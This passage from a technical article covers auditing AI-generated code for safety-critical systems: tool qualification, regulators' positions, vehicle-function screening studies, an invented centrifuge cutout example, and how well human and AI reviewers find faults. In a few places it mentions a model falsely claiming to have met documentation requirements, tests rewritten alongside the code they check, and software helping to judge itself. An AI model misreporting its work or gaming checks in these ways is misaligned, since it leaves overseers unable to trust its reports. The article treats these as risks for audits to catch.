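- a process for reporting and resolving its errors;
- controls to ensure that developers use only the qualified version.

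The tool may need to be qualified again after any release that changes its abilities. Developers who wanted to qualify a language model would therefore have to keep using one version, which they can't do if their online provider replaces its models every few months.

Another problem, which Charrier (2026) of the embedded-software company Wind River points out in *AI-Based Tooling*, is that a model's results are probabilistic and fit poorly with a process that expects predictable tools. Developers can reduce this variation by always taking the most probable next token, but the model may then repeat the same wrong answer every time. Showing in advance which programs the model will misjudge is harder. The verifier that Mohsin and colleagues trained accepted about a quarter of the real mistakes made by other code generators, so it could not meet a requirement to catch nearly all of them. Seres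 concludes that qualification is not currently feasible for language models.

Developers can avoid this difficulty by using a conventional tool to accept or reject the model's output. For example, a model can suggest a formal proof and a proof checker can verify it. The developers then need to qualify the checker but not the model, because the checker will reject an invalid proof.

### Regulators' positions

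Rules for AI in safety-critical systems deal with two situations. In the first, the finished product contains a trained model, such as a neural network that recognises a runway from camera images. In the second, a language model helps to write an ordinary program, such as the door controller, and the finished product contains no AI. Most recent regulatory work concerns the first.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first rules for AI in aviation in November 2025. They cover systems that learn from data, and EASA plans to extend them to generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026. EASA (2026) also asked for comments by 12 August on new guidance covering more types of AI and more autonomous uses. Aviation standards bodies planned to publish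 a separate AI standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software likewise concerns devices that contain AI.

In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. Otherwise, EASA suggests, developers should qualify the tool according to the risk. This matches the existing approach to other tools and would presumably apply to code generators, although the paper discusses AI tools in general.

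The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also proposes to work within current aviation safety requirements and to treat AI as a tool, with people clearly responsible for the results. The FAA's *Generative AI Tools and Services* policy applies to the agency's own employees and contractors, and doesn't set rules for software that manufacturers submit for approval.

International standards bodies have addressed the use of AI in development more directly. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using AI to design and develop one. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, also covers using AI to verify safety functions, according to the British standards body BSI. ELISA describes a draft appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which could become the most relevant guidance for developers who use language models.

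None of these documents settles whether an authority should approve safety-critical code because a model wrote it under particular controls, or reject it just because a model wrote it. Developers submitting model-written code therefore have to apply the existing standards and agree on an approach with the authority early in the project.

### The dispute over certification

Ladkin considered whether code "developed" by a language model could satisfy any of the main standards, and his quick answer was "no". The software part of IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements, and he argued that a model might generate false claims to have met them all. He also knew of no standard that provides for model-written code.

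This is a strong argument against accepting a model's own account of its work, but a weaker one against a team that uses a model to draft code and then produces the requirements, reviews and test records itself. The FAA accepts alternatives to DO-178C, and the standard already has a procedure for deciding when tools need qualification, so the lack of a special provision isn't decisive either.

The opposing view is that an assessor should judge the evidence and disregard who or what wrote the code. Wei and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that code accepted with minimal review has no path to certification, but they consider the formal evidence from FORGE, their system for checking model-written Java, a step towards certification. Seres takes a similar practical view and recommends that developers track every item an AI tool produces and record whether someone has reviewed it.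 His company sells software for this kind of work, so it has a commercial interest in that approach. Thomas and Wagner take a position between the two sides. They see substantial benefits in using models as support tools but consider them a significant source of risk without safeguards.

Part of the disagreement is about when the evidence has to exist. Charrier mentions that AI can infer requirements from existing code. This helps people understand old software, but requirements written from new code can repeat its mistakes, just as contracts can. If the door program lacks brackets, the AI will write a requirement that the motor runs whenever maintenance mode is active, and the code will pass its tests. The team therefore needs to approve the requirements before generating any code.

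Who wrote the code can also matter, even when the evidence looks identical, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how many were wrong before the checks. If the checks accept 1% of incorrect programs, about 0.1% of the accepted programs will be wrong for a team that gets 90% of its programs right beforehand, and about 1% for a model that gets only half of them right. An assessor who has seen the same checks work well on human code can't assume they will work as well on a model's code, particularly if the model makes different kinds of mistakes.

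This difference shrinks as the checks get stronger. If a sound proof covers everything the program must do, no wrong program passes, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the code. Most safety-critical projects also depend on reviews and tests that miss some faults, so their developers need to know how often the model's code is wrong when it reaches those checks and which of its faults the checks tend to miss.

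## Auditing AI-written code for a safety-critical system

Before a safety-critical program goes into use, someone has to bring together the evidence about it, judge that evidence and sign a decision. For a model-written program, this audit must cover the rejected candidates as well as the chosen one, because a clean test result means less when it comes from the best of many attempts. The methods in the earlier sections fit together in this order:

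1. Write down what the program must do and which of its failures could hurt someone. A person who understands the equipment approves both lists before anyone generates code.
2. Record the model and its version, the settings, the full prompt and every candidate.
3. Have people who wrote neither the prompt nor the code write the acceptance tests from the requirements, without looking at any candidate. They hold some tests back until the team has chosen a program.
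4. Run the required checks on every candidate and discard those that fail.
5. Run the survivors on the same inputs and find the cause of each disagreement.
6. Try to prove the properties whose violation would be most dangerous.
7. Use a learned verifier to decide what reviewers should read first.
8. Have at least two qualified people review the chosen program separately.
9. Decide, and list the doubts that remain and who is responsible for each.

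For step 2, Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record that also includes the rule for selecting a candidate, the tests that were skipped or timed out, and any disagreements between reviewers. Some providers change a model without renaming it, and the record should mention this too. Step 3 reserves some tests because a test used to choose the program no longer counts as held out.

Some programs need a deeper audit than others. Thomas and Wagner classify engineering uses of language models by how independently the model works, what impact its output has, and how easily people can observe that output. A team can use these three criteria to decide how much work to put into each step.

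### Checks that can veto a candidate

Some checks can reject a candidate whatever the other evidence shows. Others can only help to order the candidates.

| Evidence | Its role in the audit |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't compile or breaks a required coding rule | Veto |
| It fails a test whose expected result a person has approved | Veto |
| A proof attempt finds a counterexample that can really occur | Veto |
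| A reviewer has a specific objection that nobody has answered | Veto |
| A proof attempt runs out of time | Blocks acceptance if the audit requires a proof, but doesn't show a fault |
| Surviving candidates disagree | Stops the audit until someone finds the cause |
| It fails a generated test that nobody has checked | Ranking only |
| It breaks an advisory coding rule | Ranking only |
| A learned verifier gives it a high or low score | Ranking only, and a guide for reviewers |

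A high verifier score must never override a failed safety test, because a program that fails a sound test is wrong. Anyone who suspects the test should check it against the requirement. If the test is faulty, they must correct it and rerun it on every candidate, including those it eliminated.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. *Generation and Verification* (2026) compared generated code with production code from the automotive supplier AUMOVIO on 822 functions. On two C rule checkers, the company's code averaged 2.45 and 2.20 violations per function, more than the code from any of the models. The generated functions contained many local safeguards, such as checks for null pointers, which lower the violation count. Human engineers often leave these out because another part of the program already guarantees the condition they test. A clean result therefore shows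 mainly that the code follows familiar patterns.

Tests can also miss most faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined test suites for programs written by five models. The corrected suites detected at most about 30% of the faults, even with inputs known to trigger them and a written description of the intended behaviour. A person still has to check the expected outputs.

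### Screening vehicle functions before human review

*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) describes a screening pipeline from Volvo Cars, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. Before an engineer sees a generated program, the pipeline checks whether it compiles, runs and passes every test in a traffic simulator.

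The researchers asked six models to write four driving functions in Python, 20 times each, producing 480 programs. The table shows how many of the 20 programs for each model and function passed everything.

| Function | GPT-4 | Best of the five open models |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Move right if another vehicle is in the same lane | 18 | at most 2 |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front | 6 | 3 |
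| Change lane to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | 0 |

Seven scenarios that the prompt didn't describe tested the collision-avoidance function. In three of them, a vehicle cuts in and brakes, leaving 0.4 seconds to respond. In two more, another vehicle also blocks the way out. The last two check that the car doesn't react when it has no reason to.

Compiling and running the code would have caught few of GPT-4's mistakes. Of its 40 programs for the two hardest functions, only three failed to run, while 30 ran but failed in the simulator. Some used the wrong safety threshold and changed lane too late. Across all the models, other programs divided by the difference between two cars' speeds, which is zero when the speeds match. Others requested a lane change twice and left the road. CodeGemma's programs often assumed that the first car in the list was the one ahead, regardless of its position.

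The published requirement for the braking function gives the speed limit as 10 m/s², but m/s² is a unit of acceleration. This may only be a misprint in the paper, but step 1 of an audit should catch such errors, because code generated from an unclear requirement is based on a guess about what it means.

The screening saves engineers from reading useless code, but the study doesn't measure how many of the programs that passed were safe. This is a serious gap for the hardest function, where only one program passed. If the seven scenarios let through even 5% of wrong programs, that one could have passed by luck. The models are also old, so their success rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

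*On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion pipeline that sends the simulator's report back to the model so it can repair its code, and repeats this until every test passes or the attempts run out. An audit of the resulting program therefore needs different scenarios from those used during repair.

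### A constructed example: cutting power to a motor

The machine, candidates and results in this example are invented to show how the steps work.

A motor spins the rotor of a laboratory centrifuge. The rotor is rated for 3,300 revolutions per minute (rpm), and above that speed it could burst and injure someone nearby. Cutting the power is safe because the rotor then slows down by itself. Every 10 milliseconds, the controller calls a function that determines whether the power may stay on. The function receives a speed reading and a flag that shows whether the reading is valid. If a reading is missing, the flag is false and the speed is set to 0.

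The engineers begin with three requirements:

- Cut the power if a reading is above 3,000 rpm.
- Once the power is off, keep it off until an operator resets the controller.
- Don't cut the power because of a reading of 3,000 rpm or below.

A model writes 16 candidates. A test engineer who hasn't seen them writes tests from the requirements.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation and required rules | 11 of 16 pass | Discard 5 |
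| Requirement tests | 6 of 11 pass | Discard 5 |
| Comparison of the 6 survivors | With a reading missing, 4 leave the power on and 2 cut it at once | Accept nothing |

Of the five candidates that fail the tests, two turn the power back on as soon as the rotor slows, and two cut it at exactly 3,000 rpm. The fifth cuts the power late because it averages the last ten readings to smooth out noise. The motor can gain 2,000 rpm per second, or 20 rpm between readings, and at that rate the average lags about 90 rpm behind the true speed. The program's comments justify the averaging convincingly, and a learned verifier gives it the highest score of any candidate, 0.97, but failing the test rules it out regardless of its score.

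The six survivors pass every test because the tests contain only valid readings. Only the comparison includes missing readings. The PatchDiff study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found that such differences aren't unusual.

A majority vote would choose one of the four programs that leave the power on. These treat the missing reading as a speed of 0, so if the sensor cable breaks, nothing will stop the motor from speeding up. The other two would stop the centrifuge in that case, but they also stop it whenever electrical noise causes a single missed reading. Operators who get tired of this might bypass the cutout.

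No requirement covers a missing reading, so there is no standard for judging either behaviour. The right decision is to accept none of the 16 candidates.

The engineers must now decide how many missing readings the machine can tolerate. Suppose the last valid reading is 3,000 rpm and the next three are missing. By the third, 30 milliseconds later, the speed could be 3,060 rpm. The switch takes another 50 milliseconds to cut the power, and in that time the speed could rise by another 100 rpm. The highest possible speed is therefore 3,160 rpm, safely below the rotor's rating. The engineers add a fourth requirement: cut the power on the third missing reading in a row, but not on the first or second.

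Neither group of survivors meets this requirement. The model writes 16 new candidates from the revised list, and the test engineer adds tests for one, two and three missing readings.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation and required rules | 13 of 16 pass | Discard 3 |
| Old and new requirement tests | 9 of 13 pass | Discard 4 |
| Comparison of the 9 survivors | No disagreement | Continue |
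| Proof of the power-cut properties | 7 proved, 1 counterexample, 1 out of time | Discard 1, set 1 aside, add a test |
| Verifier scores for the 7 | 0.71 to 0.93 | Use as a reading guide |
| Reserve tests on the chosen program | All pass | Continue |
| Separate reviews by two people | One unchecked assumption about timing | Add a hardware timer |
| Final decision | No unanswered objection | Accept for trials on the machine |

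The counterexample comes from a program that counts missing readings and cuts the power when the count equals 3. If the sensor stays disconnected, the count keeps rising past 3. The reset then turns the power back on without clearing the count, so the count never equals 3 again and the motor runs with no protection. The tests and the comparison missed this because they reset the controller only after the sensor had recovered.

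The auditors choose the shortest of the seven proved programs, because it is the easiest to review, although the verifier ranks it third:

```c
#include <stdbool.h>

static bool tripped = false;
static int missing = 0;

void reset(void) { tripped = false; }

bool power_on(bool valid, unsigned int rpm) {
    if (valid) {
        missing = 0;
        if (rpm > 3000u) { tripped = true; }
    } else {
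        if (missing < 3) { missing = missing + 1; }
        if (missing >= 3) { tripped = true; }
    }
    return !tripped;
}
```

The proof covers four properties. The function returns false after any valid reading above 3,000 rpm. It also returns false on the third missing reading in a row. Once it has returned false, it keeps returning false until a reset. It never starts returning false for any other reason. Without the last property, a function that always returned false, and so always cut the power, would pass.

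In its written comments, the verifier identifies `missing` as the riskiest part because its value carries over between calls. The reviewers start there and confirm that no other code changes it. One of them points out that the proof covers what happens when the controller calls the function, but nothing guarantees that the controller will call it. If the controller freezes, the power stays on. The engineers add a separate hardware timer that cuts the power if the calls stop.

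The final record lists three doubts. A stuck sensor could keep reporting a valid 2,900 rpm while the motor speeds up, which this function can't detect. The power switch could jam closed. The acceleration figure of 2,000 rpm per second comes from a data sheet, so someone must measure the actual acceleration. An engineer takes responsibility for each doubt, and the centrifuge can't go into normal use until all three are resolved.

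### How well people and AI systems find faults

Human reviewers often disagree with each other and with earlier decisions. In METR's study of AI patches, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They didn't know who had written any of the patches, and they approved only 68% of the 47. METR scaled its results to allow for this. The acceptance rate for AI patches was 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rate before scaling and 24.2 points below it afterwards.

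The maintainers rejected each patch mainly because it didn't fix the problem, broke something else, or had poor-quality code. Code quality can be a matter of taste, but the first two reasons are faults that the tests had missed. The reviews were somewhat artificial because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

In an older study that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers assessing each. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. One person's approval is therefore weak evidence, and when two reviewers disagree, it is worth finding out why before settling the disagreement.

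AI reviewers vary even more. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known bugs to the changes that introduced them and asked AI systems to review those changes. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments could badly overestimate its ability to find serious faults. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such systems should help human reviewers but not decide what to merge.

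Newer systems do considerably better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and counted a bug as found if it appeared in the reviewer's top five comments. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%, up from 47.7% for the best system five months earlier. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Pereira and colleagues, who mostly tested older or smaller models, because Yang and colleagues also let their systems explore the whole project.

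In the most encouraging result, the best AI system found 64.2% of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed and that people discovered only after merging the change. If a person finds 60% of the bugs in a program and an AI reviewer finds 64% of the rest, about 14% remain. The 64% was measured on bugs that people had missed, so this calculation doesn't have to assume that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. It does assume that someone acts on the AI reviewer's comments.

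These systems may be less useful for safety-critical work than their benchmark results suggest. On 800 tasks from one company's private code, their performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Most safety-critical code is also private. The systems ran code in fewer than 10% of their steps, and some relied on misleading comments or descriptions. The benchmark measures only how many known bugs a system finds, so it provides little information about false alarms. People probably made most of the faults in both benchmarks, and their mistakes may differ from a model's.

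Giving AI comments to human reviewers may not help them find the worst faults. Yang and colleagues summarise a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The comments drew their attention elsewhere. It therefore seems safer for reviewers to record their own findings before reading the AI review. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also supports using both human and AI reviewers, since AI tools found only about 40% of the problems that human reviewers had raised.

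*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, citing in part the rise in the best SWE-bench scores from about 1.7% to more than 70%. But those scores count patches that pass tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such patches. SWE-bench also tests whether agents can fix reported bugs, while a reviewer has to notice unreported ones. The rapid improvement that Yang and colleagues measured supports the argument better, but a reviewer that misses more than a quarter of known bugs can't be the last check on safety-critical software.

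### Signs that an audit is failing

An audit can complete every step on paper and still provide little protection. These are some of the warning signs:

- Someone changes a test in the same edit as the code it checks. The new test may simply describe what the program does. Any change to an acceptance test should cite the requirement that justifies it.
- Reviewers approve everything. Nouri and colleagues suggest slipping programs that have already failed into the review queue. A reviewer who catches at least half of such programs has at most a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so five misses are a strong sign of a problem.
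- All the checks come from one model's reading of the requirements. If the model in the motor example had also written the tests, it might have treated a missing reading as 0 rpm there too, and the four dangerous programs would have passed.
- The program helps to judge itself. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair experiment on PHP, a programming language, in which the patched software took part in running its own tests.
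- Reviewers see a list of passed checks before they see the code. The industrial system in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) attaches test results to each patch to increase confidence in it. Those results belong in the record, but they may discourage a reviewer from looking hard.
- The team has never ended a round by accepting nothing.

Researchers still know little about how often reviewers of AI-written code become complacent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers' opinions and calls for experiments on fatigue and excessive trust in automated systems. Until better figures exist, a team has to measure complacency among its own reviewers.

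### Auditing again after a change

A change to the code, the tools or the machine can make earlier evidence out of date. How much the team has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The code | All required checks and proofs, a comparison with the old version, and review of the change and everything that depends on it |
| The compiler or its settings | Tests of the compiled program, timing measurements and hardware tests |
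| The model or prompt that generates code | Measurement of how often its candidates are wrong, before auditing any new ones |
| The learned verifier | Its calibration and error rates |
| The requirements, hazards or equipment | The whole audit, starting from step 1 |

A new compiler doesn't affect a proof about the source code, but it produces different machine code. In the motor example, the team would repeat the overspeed and missing-reading tests on the real controller and measure the function's running time again.

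Switching to a new generating model doesn't make an already accepted program less safe, but the new model's candidates may be wrong more or less often than the old one's, or in different ways. Nouri and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models ranked second and third on the simple driving functions but last on the complex ones, and they recommend evaluating every combination of model and task separately. Checks can also behave differently on new kinds of code. One patch filter that Wu and colleagues discuss kept all 29 correct patches in its original evaluation, but rejected 3 out of 10 in a later study with different patches.

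Changes outside the software are the easiest to overlook. Suppose the laboratory replaces the centrifuge motor with one that accelerates twice as fast, at 4,000 rpm per second. Every test still passes and the proof still holds. With a working sensor, the rotor can now reach 3,240 rpm before it loses power, which is still safe. But if three readings are missing, it can reach 3,320 rpm, which is above its rating.
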